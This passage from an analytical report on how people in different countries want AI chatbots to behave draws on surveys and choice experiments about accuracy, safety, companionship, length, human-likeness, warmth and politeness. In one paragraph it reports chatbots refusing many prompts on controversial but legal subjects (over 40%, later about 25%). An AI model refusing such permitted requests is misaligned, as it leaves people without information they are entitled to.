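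Accuracy meant consistently accurate and reliable information. Safety meant measures to stop the AI from generating or promoting illegal, dangerous or harmful content. The other two aims were reducing bias so that the AI treats different groups fairly, and encouraging positive values through what the questionnaire called an aspirational view of society.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report the average and spread of the ratings in each country, which is enough to estimate how much of the variance lies between countries. On accuracy, each country's average is 0.44 points from the midpoint of the two, so the variance between countries is 0.44 squared, or 0.19. The variance within countries averages 2.20, so about 8% of the total of 2.39 lies between countries. The table gives the same calculation for the other aims, with the two countries weighted equally.

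| Aim | United States, average | Germany, average | Gap in scale points | Estimated between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.88 | 8.1% |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | 0.36 | 1.1% |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.79 | 5.4% |
| Aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.12 | 0.1% |

Accuracy has the largest between-country share of disagreement, although it's a subject on which people expect countries to agree. Both countries' averages are well above the middle of the scale, and they differ only in how much importance they attach to accuracy. That difference would not be a reason to make a German version of a chatbot less accurate, even if the share were much higher. When people all want the same thing, a between-country share can reflect differences in how strongly they want it, and there is no conflict for localization to resolve.

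Americans may also tend to give higher ratings than Germans, whatever they are rating. Their average across the four aims was 5.44, compared with 4.90 for Germans, and they rated reducing bias higher than Germans rated any of the four. Relative to each country's own average, safety mattered more to Germans than to Americans. The samples came from different survey companies, Prolific in the United States and Bilendi in Germany, and the companies' panels may differ in ways that have little to do with nationality.

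Experience with AI explains part of the gap. About 27% of the Germans had never used AI applications, compared with 11% of the Americans. In Germany, people with little experience rated the aims much lower than frequent users did, while in the United States experience made little difference, so the two countries' ratings were closer among frequent users. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the national differences could shrink as the two countries' use of AI becomes more similar.

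But experience with AI can't explain most of the gap on accuracy. When the researchers controlled for AI use, political views, gender and other personal characteristics, Americans still rated accuracy 0.82 points higher. The difference was 0.26 points on safety and 0.65 on reducing bias, while the small difference on the aspirational aim was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Women rated safety about half a point higher than comparable men did, roughly twice the adjusted difference between Germans and Americans. Giving the two countries different defaults would therefore do little to help a company satisfy people who disagree about safety measures.

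The tiny share for the aspirational aim is harder to interpret because the question referred to "positive societal values" without naming any. A religious conservative and a secular liberal might both give a 6 while imagining opposite AI behaviour. Similarly, respondents to the World Values Survey can agree that family is important but disagree about what that means in practice. The question about accuracy has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

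Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that strong supporters of free speech attached more importance to accuracy, safety and reducing bias. This surprised them, because people who value free speech tend to resist moderation on social media. They suggest that people may not see AI output as equivalent to human speech, which would fit the stricter standards in the 33-country survey. A simpler explanation is that respondents were describing what they look for in a product, and someone can want safety measures in a product without wanting a government to impose them. People who tend to give high ratings would also produce a positive correlation, even if their views on free speech had no effect.

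### AI companions and trust in governments

Surveys have also asked about behaviour that has no close equivalent in debates over free speech, such as an AI system acting as a friend or romantic partner. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries about AI during 2025, in seven rounds called Global Dialogues. According to CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, 54% of respondents found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, and 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable. Only 11% would personally consider a romantic relationship with an AI, so some people accept such relationships for others but would not consider one themselves.

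These worldwide percentages measure total disagreement, but not how much of it lies between countries. Two randomly chosen respondents would disagree about AI companions for lonely people almost 50% of the time, which is the maximum for a yes/no question. They would disagree about AI romantic partners 28% of the time.

CIP argues that communities have fundamentally different values about relationships and boundaries with technology. That may be right, but researchers can't confirm it from the pooled figures. They could calculate the between-country share from CIP's published data, though they would have to correct for small samples. The seven rounds had 6,000 participants in total, or about 860 per round. If each round drew equally from 70 countries, each country would have about 12 respondents, and chance alone would produce an apparent between-country share of about 8%. Grouping countries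 into regions would reduce this problem but could hide differences between neighbouring countries.

In the Global Dialogues, 54.5% of parents used AI companions, compared with 42.2% of non-parents, and parents were less strict about children's use of AI. Still, 73% of respondents favoured actively discouraging children from becoming emotionally attached to AI. A separate default for children therefore has much broader support than any single rule for adults, although the pooled figures don't show whether that support extends to every country.

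*Public Opinion*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 52% of respondents worldwide felt some excitement about using AI for companionship, compared with 42% in the United States. This suggests a modest national difference. If the two groups were countries of equal size, only 1% of the disagreement would lie between them. But comparing one country with a worldwide average hides the countries with the highest and lowest figures, and people can be unexcited about AI companions without objecting to them.

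Countries differ far more in whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI reports that 31% do in the United States and 81% in Singapore. If these two countries were the same size, about 25% of the disagreement would lie between them. They were at opposite ends of the survey, so most pairs would be closer. In the 33-country survey, by contrast, regulation by both governments and technology companies was the most popular option everywhere except Taiwan. People in different countries may therefore want similar restrictions on AI but disagree about who should be in charge of them.

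### What the answers leave out

Respondents in the 33-country survey chose which kinds of content generative AI "should be able to create", in the words of The Wire's chart. Someone who answers no might want a law against the content, might want companies to block it voluntarily, or might just dislike it. These views have different consequences for an AI system's default behaviour. A person who would ban AI insults to religion wants the system to refuse every user who asks for them, while a person who only dislikes such insults may be happy for others to request them.

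Respondents also have to imagine the content. When asked about AI offending religion, one person may picture a mild joke about priests and another a cruel cartoon of a prophet. If people in different countries tend to imagine different things, those differences explain some of the gap in their answers. The word "culture" may also mean different things to different people, so *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026), a multinational survey, asked people to describe it in their own words before showing them a list of cultural categories. The survey needed new questions because no validated questionnaire existed for comparing views of cultural harm from AI across countries.

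Everyday requests also fall outside these broad categories. The Future of Free Speech tested six major chatbots on 268 prompts about controversial but legal subjects, such as transgender athletes in women's sports and the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. In 2024 the chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts, and a year later about 25%. Someone who doesn't want AI to offend minorities may still want a chatbot to set out the arguments about transgender athletes. The share of a country's people who reject offensive AI content is therefore a poor guide to how many of these prompts they would want a chatbot to refuse.

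People may not follow their stated preferences when they see an actual response. Someone who says that AI should never mock religion may laugh at a gentle joke about their own. Someone who rates accuracy highest may choose a confident wrong answer because they can't tell that it's wrong, and someone who accepts refusals in principle may be irritated by one that interrupts their work. To find out whether these reactions differ between countries, researchers have to show the same responses to people in several countries.

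## Experiments in which people choose between chatbot responses

In a choice experiment, people choose, rank or rate AI responses, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would want. The largest such experiment found little difference between five countries in the values people favoured in answers to everyday requests, about matters such as travel and household budgets. That makes it a weaker guide to disagreement about religion, sexuality and politics. Other experiments have covered more divisive subjects and many more countries, but most of those countries had too few participants for a reliable comparison.

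### Everyday requests in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the largest experiment, which Meta ran. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to the country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60. Translators put the prompts and responses into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, but half of the Indian participants chose to read them in English.

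Participants picked one of four responses to each prompt, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The model wrote three of them to differ along a single value dimension, with one response at each end and a balanced one in between. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was either traditional versus secular-rational values or survival versus self-expression. For the rest, it was either individualism versus collectivism or traditional versus progressive gender roles. The fourth response was the model's default, written when the researchers asked only for a short answer.

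Some of the contrasts were rather contrived. In answer to a question about who the Normans were, the traditional response praised a noble people who brought honour and chivalry to the medieval world, while the secular-rational one described how they established a network of power relations. Only the default response to a question about changing a flat tyre explained how to do it, and the self-expression response suggested that the job could be meditative and deepen the user's connection with the car.

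The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived the two main scales from World Values Survey questions on subjects that divide countries, such as abortion, homosexuality and the importance of God. But the scales did not explain differences between countries in which chatbot responses people chose. The distributions of participants' average scores looked similar in all five countries, with the centre near "balanced". The researchers suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political, and they warn against assuming that social surveys apply directly to chatbots.

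It isn't clear whether traditional versus secular responses separated the countries slightly more than survival versus self-expression responses did, because the study shows the country results as scatterplots of individual scores, which are hard to turn into precise averages. The plots also leave out the prompts on gender roles. Those might have been a better test, since about 20% of the variation in answers about traditional gender roles lay between countries in the 30-country student survey.

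### Who chose the default response

The clearest national difference the researchers report is in how often people chose the default response. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. If the five countries are weighted equally, about 3% of the variation in these choices lies between countries. The share would be 7% for the United States and India alone.

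Americans may have preferred a plain answer, and Indians may have been more receptive to one that expressed values. But people who picked at random would have chosen the default 25% of the time, so a lower figure could also mean that more participants in India were inattentive or found the options hard to tell apart. The model wrote all the responses in English, and the default may have lost some clarity in translation.

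The default response usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, but the researchers left it out of the main scores because including it would have given those values two chances of being chosen. Leaving it out was right if Americans chose it because it answered the question, but if they chose it partly for its values, the main scores make Americans and Indians look more alike than they are.

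### How much of the spread is chance

Chance could account for much of the spread in scores within each country, because each score was an average of very few choices. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two main scales, a typical participant saw about seven on each. After the researchers removed prompts where the participant chose the default, about three choices per scale remained in the United States and four to five in India.

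The spread of scores within each country doesn't on its own prove that compatriots want different values from a chatbot. If participants had ignored these values and picked at random among the three remaining responses, making an average of 3.5 choices each, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the pattern in all five countries. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have judged the responses on other grounds. They could find out how much of the spread reflects consistent preferences by checking whether people who chose traditional responses to half of the prompts also tended to choose them for the other half.

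Chance has far less effect on the comparison between countries, so the similarity between countries is a firmer result than the diversity within them. An average over 3,000 people would typically be off by only about 0.004. If the between-country share had been 31%, as it was for sexuality in the World Values Survey, the country averages would typically have differed from the common average by about 0.15, and the scatterplots would have looked very different from one another.

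Correcting for noise would raise the between-country share, but such a small gap would still be a poor reason to build a national version.

### A preference for a response that nobody offers

Choice experiments can miss a national difference if the responses are too similar. The Meta researchers give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of users would like the chatbot to affirm their faith, while another would prefer a secular answer about how healing takes time. If the model almost always writes secular answers, both groups will choose among those, and their choices won't show that they wanted different things.

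Researchers tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts and found that, in English, nearly all of them consistently favoured secular-rational and self-expression values. When a model wrote four responses separately, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. When the researchers asked each model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, without specifying which values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

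Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 20% in another want a religious answer to a certain kind of prompt, and choose one whenever it is offered. The table shows how the apparent difference between the countries shrinks when fewer sets of responses include a religious answer.

| Sets that include a religious answer | Chosen in the first country | Chosen in the second country | Apparent gap (points) | Apparent between-country share |
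|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 20% | 40 | 16.7% |
| 60% | 36% | 12% | 24 | 7.9% |
| 15% | 9% | 3% | 6 | 1.6% |

At 15%, a researcher would wrongly conclude that country hardly matters and that few people anywhere want a religious answer. The bias would be greatest on the subjects where models respond most uniformly, so it could change the ranking of subjects as well as lower all the shares.

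Differences between languages can create the opposite error. In Hindi, some of the 21 models shifted towards traditional and survival values. If an experimenter let a model write separate responses in Hindi and English, Indians might choose more traditional responses than Americans simply because they were offered more of them.

The problem also affects training, because companies use people's choices to teach models which responses to give. The Meta researchers fine-tuned two Llama models to favour traditional values, using another AI model to pick the most traditional response in each set. When the sets came from 21 models that had answered separately, the retrained models gave the more traditional answer in only 53% to 59% of comparisons with the originals, where 50% would mean no change. When the sets were deliberately varied, they did so in 70% to 83% of comparisons. A company could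 therefore collect many thousands of choices in a devout country and still learn too little to make a chatbot that suits people there.

In Meta's own experiment, the researchers chose responses that clearly differed, so similar responses can't explain why the five countries looked alike. A more likely reason is the ordinary subject matter, since few people have a strong cultural stake in how a chatbot describes, for example, the Normans.

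### Conversations about values and controversies

*The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes prompts on ordinary and divisive subjects, both of which are needed to compare the two. In November and December 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects of their own choice. Each participant had three types of conversation to divide these between. Unguided conversations were mostly neutral or about practical tasks. For the other two types, the researchers asked participants to discuss their values or a controversial subject.

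Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant scored each response. The conversation then continued with pairs of responses from the highest-scoring model. If nationality matters more on divisive subjects, it should account for more of the variation in scores for conversations about values and controversies than for unguided ones.

Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models changed with the type of conversation, the group participants belonged to, and their individual quirks. This doesn't show that disagreement between countries grows as the subject becomes more controversial. Controversy could also increase disagreement within countries, which would leave the between-country share unchanged or lower it.

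PRISM has too few participants from most countries to give a precise answer about them. Its samples from Britain and the United States are larger, and the researchers designed them to resemble those countries' populations. If the other thousand or so participants came in equal numbers from 73 countries, there would be about 14 from each, and chance alone would make about 7% of the disagreement appear to lie between countries. The numbers are surely uneven, so some countries will have very few participants. The average participant held about five conversations, so most had no more than two of each type.

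The Meta researchers also point out that PRISM has only one rater per prompt, so two people from different countries never judged the same set of responses. If Brazilians gave lower scores than Britons in conversations about controversial topics, they might have judged more strictly or raised subjects that the models handled badly. Kirk and colleagues found that people's backgrounds helped predict which subjects they raised, although people from very different backgrounds often raised similar ones.

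All the participants spoke English, and English speakers from different countries may have more in common with one another than their compatriots do. Many of the models they judged are also now obsolete, so a low score for a clumsy refusal in 2023 is weak evidence of how people would react to a more tactful refusal from a current chatbot.

Researchers can also use PRISM to check whether people's choices reflect the qualities they say matter to them, and whether the match is closer in some countries than in others. In the opening survey, participants said how important various qualities were to them in a language model, and described in their own words how they would like one to behave. After each conversation, they rated their highest-scoring response on the same qualities and said how much each quality had influenced their choice. Researchers would need to account for experience with AI,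 as in the survey of Germans and Americans, because 10% of participants were not familiar with language models at all.

Kirk and colleagues also let groups of participants pick their favourite model, then worked out how satisfied the whole population would be with it. Larger and more representative groups made choices that spread satisfaction better, especially for minorities. The same presumably applies to a national default. If a company consulted only urban graduates in India, its Indian version might suit many other Indians no better than the global one.

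### Rankings with reasons

OpenAI's collective alignment study used prompts closer to the subjects on which people expect countries to differ. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. The researchers built the prompts around debatable parts of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). These included principles on political manipulation, erotica and gore, and presenting any point of view on a spectrum of opinion. To make the responses differ, the researchers had a model describe several views of the ideal answer and then write a response to match each.

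OpenAI compared the participants' preferences with its Model Spec and found that the gaps clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience. This comparison measured disagreement between the participants and a company document, not between countries, although these subjects may well divide countries too. If people in all 19 countries objected equally to a rule, the gap with the Model Spec would be large and the gap between countries would be zero. The average participant might also appear to agree with a rule that half the countries found too strict and half too lax.

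After ranking the responses, participants rated six possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The researchers published the results as a dataset called CoVal, with 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The criteria help explain why people disagree. On a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one participant wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context, while another wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it.

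A shorter version of CoVal keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. In this version, an answer to the question about Senegal should be neutral, factual and well sourced and should mention gender equality, but it no longer has to include the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. A preference held mainly in one of the 19 countries could easily disappear from it.

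The choice of countries could change the result on sexuality. One prompt comes from a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". According to the short version, a good answer affirms that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Countries differ so much on sexual morality in the World Values Survey that a panel drawn from other countries might well have rejected that criterion. It might still have agreed on another criterion in the list, that the parent should express unconditional love for the child.

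A follow-up study offers some evidence that the criteria apply beyond the original participants. The researchers asked 685 of those participants, who had helped to write the criteria, and a more international group of 297 new people from 31 countries to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. In both groups, the response that better satisfied the criteria won a little over 60% of the comparisons. But there were fewer than 10 new participants per country on average, so the criteria could have predicted choices badly in a few countries without much effect on the overall percentage.

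The study also shows that averaging hides disagreement. The criteria predicted an individual's choice only slightly better than chance, but they matched about 75% of the comparisons in the average ranking of all participants. A company that looks only at global or national average rankings will overestimate how many people its default satisfies.

### Lessons from stories

Another way to test for national preferences is to check whether people prefer answers from their own culture. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, did this with the morals people draw from stories, which could easily vary by culture. In their example, one reader of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper might conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with resources should share them.

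Wu and Piper took summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country with its own main language, and translated them all into the 14 languages. For every story, three people in each language group wrote a moral. Two morals for the same story scored 0.43 for similarity in meaning if their writers shared a language and 0.42 if they didn't, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People from the same country disagreed about what a story meant almost as much as people from different countries did.

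In a second experiment, readers in all 14 language groups made more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals for five of the stories. Some morals came from the reader's own language group, some came from another group, and some had been written for a different story. Readers slightly preferred morals from their own group, but they preferred morals that fitted the story much more strongly. Similarly, in Meta's experiment, the default response was the most popular choice in several countries and was often the one that addressed the request most directly.

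Readers also preferred morals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o to those written by people, including people from their own culture. Wu and Piper found that GPT-4o's morals varied less between languages than human ones did, even though they had told the model to answer as a native speaker from the country in question. The preference may therefore not mean that a single global model is good enough. Readers may have liked GPT-4o's fluent wording and had little chance to choose an equally fluent moral that was specific to their culture.

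The findings are a limited guide to chatbots. Each of the 14 language groups made only about 30 choices for each of the five stories, too few to tell whether some cultures care more than others about getting morals from their own culture. Readers also have less at stake in the moral of a novel than in a chatbot's answer about their religion, so someone who doesn't mind which culture a moral comes from could still strongly object to an answer that treats their faith as a superstition.

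### How to measure the share by subject

Researchers could use the open datasets from these projects to estimate the between-country share for each subject. The best starting point is Community Alignment, which Meta collected after its YouGov experiment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The model wrote most of the responses together so that they would represent different values. The median participant made 67 comparisons, enough to distinguish lasting preferences from careless choices.

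Researchers would first sort the prompts by subject and label the responses for a relevant feature, such as whether an answer mentions faith or takes a political side. For each subject, a statistical model could then divide the variation in people's choices into differences between countries, lasting differences between people in the same country, and a remainder that varies from one choice to the next. Leaving out the remainder gives:

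between-country share of lasting preferences = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance between people within countries)

Suppose that 4% of the variation in choices about religion lies between countries, 16% comes from lasting differences between people in the same country, and the remaining 80% comes from neither. Differences between countries then account for 4% of the variation in single choices, but 20% (4 divided by 20) of the variation in lasting preferences. Ranking topics by their share for single choices would be misleading if the remainder is larger for some topics than for others. Randomly reassigning participants to countries many times would show how large a between-country share chance alone can produce.

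The main difficulty with Community Alignment is that it has the least data on the topics where data would be most useful, such as politics. The researchers had a model write the ready-made opening prompts and told it to avoid subjects including politics, hate speech, misinformation and human rights. Politics therefore comes up mainly in prompts that participants wrote themselves. Participants wrote the opening prompt in 27,961 of the 90,256 conversations, after being told to discuss something important to them, such as religion, family or politics. As in PRISM, people from different countries seldom judged the same responses in these conversations.

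At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, which makes direct comparisons possible. But the model seems to have answered the translated prompts separately in each language, so people in France and Brazil may have seen different responses to the same prompt. Americans and the Indians who used English might be the easiest groups to compare, if they saw the same sets.

The participants are not typical of their countries. All needed some English to follow the instructions, and in most of the countries a large majority had been through higher education. In India, 69% were men and 74% were under 35. Meta identified a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity are closer to national targets, but couldn't do the same for education.

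The other datasets have different weaknesses. The table compares them with Community Alignment and with Meta's YouGov experiment.

| Study | People | Countries | What people judged | Main obstacle to comparing subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's YouGov experiment | 15,000 | 5 | The same translated responses to 60 prompts | Everyday subjects |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | Varied responses to ready-made and personal prompts | Little overlap on divisive subjects |
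| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 | Responses to personal prompts | One person per prompt and few people in most countries |
| CoVal | About 1,000 | 19 | Varied responses to 986 value-laden prompts | Fewer than one person per country for each prompt, on average |
| Story morals | More than 2,100 choices | 14 language groups | Pairs of morals for five stories | A single kind of task |

CoVal covers the most relevant subjects, but only about 17 people on average judged each prompt. Researchers would have to pool many prompts on sexuality or politics before comparing 19 countries. But people who agree about a request for sex education may disagree about a request for erotica, and a pooled average would not show how much they disagree about either.

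A new experiment could avoid most of these obstacles. Researchers would show people in 20 or more countries careful translations of the same responses, with prompts on subjects ranging from recipes to blasphemy. Each person would judge several prompts on every subject. Adding countries would usually improve the estimate more than adding people, because even 3,000 participants in each of five countries provide only five national averages. The researchers would also need to include in every set of responses the answers that people in each country might want, perhaps by first asking local participants to write their own answers, as Meta did in its pilot study.

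## Tone, length and human-like manner

Countries probably differ little over how long a chatbot's answers should be, but they differ noticeably over how much it should resemble a person. The evidence on length comes mainly from websites where people vote between two anonymous responses, while the evidence on human-likeness comes from surveys and experiments in which researchers changed a chatbot's manner. The findings on warmth are mixed, and politeness is the hardest to compare because each language expresses it differently.

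### Length and formatting

People on these voting sites tend to prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers users worldwide, about a third in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 English words) longer than its rival, but only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. *PARIKSHA* (2024) found a slight preference for longer responses among people judging answers in several languages, though it weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. Both results pool all participants, so they don't show whether the preference is stronger in some countries.

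Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on French-language responses from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. After controlling for each response's model, formatting and vocabulary, they found that a response one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning. It would therefore win about 52% of the time against an otherwise evenly matched response.

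A figure so close to half could mean that French speakers hardly care about length, or that those who want long answers and those who want short ones almost cancel out. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary draft, found evidence of real disagreement among English-speaking users of LMArena, another comparison site. Their tastes differed mainly over style, including length, tone, readability and formatting. If tastes vary as widely inside every country, the between-country share for length will be low. But English speakers live in many countries, so some of the variation Caoui found could lie between countries.

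Rankings of models offer weak evidence that French speakers' tastes are not distinctive. LMArena publishes one ranking based on all its users' votes and another for French alone. Zilinskas and colleagues found that Compar:IA's ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the French ranking and 0.79 with the overall one. If French speakers had distinctive tastes, the correlation with the French ranking should be higher. The evidence is weak because the two comparisons covered different numbers of models and the rankings reflect accuracy as well as style.

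What people want also depends on the request. In the French votes, each standard deviation of extra bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 64% on politics and government but by only 15% on education, although the estimates for smaller subjects are imprecise. Extra length helped much more when the answers were already short. Caoui found that users liked complex language in answers about mathematics and coding but mostly disliked it in practical advice. A national default for length would suit people badly if the same person wants a short answer about a recipe and a long one about a contract.

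A low between-country share for length is therefore a reasonable inference, but none of these analyses measured it by comparing countries.

### Human-likeness

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how people react to a human-like chatbot. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, on everyday subjects such as food. They then rated the chatbot from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like).

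The average rating of how human-like the chatbot seemed was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The published averages and spreads imply that about 7% of the variation lay between these two groups of countries. The share of the variation between the ten individual countries must be at least as high, because countries within each group can differ too. But these ratings don't measure how human-like people wanted the chatbot to be.

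The researchers also asked about preferences, and 76% of participants said they would rather talk to an AI more human-like than the one they had just used. With so much agreement, the between-country share is unlikely to be very high. If answers are counted as yes or no, almost everyone in five of the countries and only about half in the other five would have to say yes for the share to reach 31%, the figure for sexuality in the World Values Survey. If the country figures ran in equal steps from 60% to 92%, the share would be about 6%.

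The desire for human-like AI differed somewhat between countries, increasing with cultural distance from the United States. The wording of the question may hide part of this difference. Americans found the chatbot more machine-like than Indonesians did, so an American and an Indonesian who both asked for it to be "more" human-like may have wanted quite different things.

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) found much larger differences, but they compared only two countries. They surveyed 116 people in China, 127 European Americans and 105 African Americans. Each participant read about one of six imaginary future systems, such as an AI that manages a home or helps conserve wildlife, and then chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The shares in the table are estimates from the published averages, weighting the two groups in each comparison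 equally.

| Ideal AI | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Share between European Americans and Chinese | Share between the two American groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% | 34% | 4% |
| Behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% | 33% | 1% |
| Takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| Keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% | 21% | 3% |
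| Needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% | 19% | 3% |

The 34% for feelings and emotions matches the figure for religious devotion in the 30-country student survey. But the feelings and emotions figure falls to about 15% when the comparison uses African Americans instead of European Americans.

The share is likely to be lower across many countries, for several reasons. Ge and colleagues chose groups they expected to differ, and a wider set would include many countries that fall between them. The samples were small, and the Chinese participants were on average almost nine years younger than the European Americans, although the groups' answers still differed after the researchers controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. Someone whose ideal future AI has feelings may still not want today's chatbots to claim to have them. Still, the evidence contradicts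 the idea that countries hardly differ over human-likeness.

### Warmth

A chatbot can be warm without imitating a person, for example by acknowledging that a user has had a hard day while still presenting itself as software. In their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied warmth and human-likeness separately. They recruited 400 people in each of the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The chatbot's design was either human-like, with a name, a human emoji, informal language and varying response speeds, or plainly mechanical. Its conversation was either warm and empathetic, with friendly follow-up questions, or factual and focused on the task. Each participant talked to a chatbot with one of the four combinations.

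On the five-point scale, the warm conversation alone made the chatbot seem 0.18 points more human-like, the human-like design alone 0.20 points, and both together 0.39 points. To measure trust, the researchers gave participants 100 points and let them send any number to the AI. The amount sent tripled, and the AI then decided how much to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one, but they wrote more messages to the most human-like version, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

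Human-like versions made Brazilians more engaged, raised their self-reported trust, and made them more inclined to see the AI as a friend. In Japan, however, the human-like design without the warm conversation lowered trust and made people less willing to use the AI again. The Japanese result is therefore a reaction to the chatbot's design and doesn't show that Japanese people dislike warmth.

Both findings need replication. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also made 108 estimates, covering the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. Even if the chatbot's manner made no difference anywhere, about five of these would look statistically significant by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory.

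The experiment also can't show how much of the disagreement about warmth lies between countries, because each participant saw only one version. Suppose warmth raised trust by 0.4 points in one country and lowered it by 0.4 in another. If individual reactions within each country had a standard deviation of 1 point, 14% of the variation in reactions would lie between the two countries. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the share would be 39%. Researchers would have to show each participant both a warm and a neutral version to tell these cases apart.

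Surveys suggest a larger national difference. Ge and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was to have a sense of connection with an AI. The average was 3.81 among Chinese participants and 2.61 among European Americans, and about 25% of the variation lay between these two groups. For the importance of having control over the AI, the figure was only 7%.

PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes related surveys by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine. Adults in China and Japan expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than adults in the United States did, and the Chinese participants expected to enjoy it more than talking to a stranger. In a separate survey at a Canadian university, students of East Asian descent were more positive than students of European descent, so part of this cultural difference exists within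 a single country.

Participants in these surveys only imagined the conversations. This may be why Japanese people seemed receptive to chatbots in the survey but reacted badly to a human-like one in the experiment. The two results don't necessarily conflict, though, because people can enjoy talking to a chatbot without wanting it to imitate a person.

Votes on comparison sites suggest that many users like a cheerful tone. According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, expressive models such as xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking once the site adjusted for tone and emoji. Caoui likewise found that English speakers preferred positive responses to neutral ones. Neither result shows whether users elsewhere feel the same. The surveys point to a considerable gap between the United States and East Asia on warmth, but how much of the disagreement lies between countries across a wider range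 of them remains unknown.

### Politeness and the grammar of politeness

None of these experiments varied politeness or directness on its own, so they don't measure how much of the disagreement about either lies between countries. Caoui found that English speakers strongly disliked tentative answers, but an answer can be confident and still tactful. People with graduate degrees are less likely than others to ask for politeness from an AI, which suggests some disagreement within countries.

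Even if everyone wanted the same degree of politeness, a chatbot would need different grammar in different languages to achieve it. French speakers have to choose between the informal *tu* and the formal *vous*, whereas English has only "you". Japanese verb endings show how formal the speaker is being, and further honorific forms express respect for the listener. If users in New York, Paris and Tokyo all wanted a chatbot to be as polite as a good shop assistant, the between-country share of disagreement would be zero, but a chatbot that used *tu* or plain Japanese verbs could still sound rude.

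These conventions come mainly from language, although countries that share a language may use it differently. People in Quebec use *tu* more readily than people in France. French people also disagree among themselves about when *tu* is appropriate, which is a reason to let each user choose.

Researchers can easily mistake a convention for a preference. In the six-country experiment, the human-like design included an informal tone. In English, that may mean little more than colloquialisms and emojis, but in Japanese it could lead a model to drop the polite verb endings, so some Japanese participants may have been reacting to bad manners. This is a guess, and experts did check that the versions were consistent across languages. The published conversations could show whether the model dropped the polite endings.

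In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a collection of human judgements of AI responses, answers in languages other than English averaged 1,157 characters, compared with 1,734 for the general set. The researchers attribute this to scripts such as those of Chinese and Korean, which need fewer characters. A 500-character limit would therefore allow a fuller answer in Chinese than in English.

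Researchers can deal with such differences by rescaling the measurements within each country, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did with the length of users' messages. But this also removes any real difference between the countries' averages, so it can't help measure the between-country share. For politeness, a better method would be to have native speakers in each country rate how polite several versions of a response sound, and then ask other people there which version they want. If the French chose *vous* and Americans chose an ordinary "you", and local raters found the two equally polite, the countries would agree about how polite a response should be and differ only in grammar.

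## How people in different countries rate harmful and offensive content

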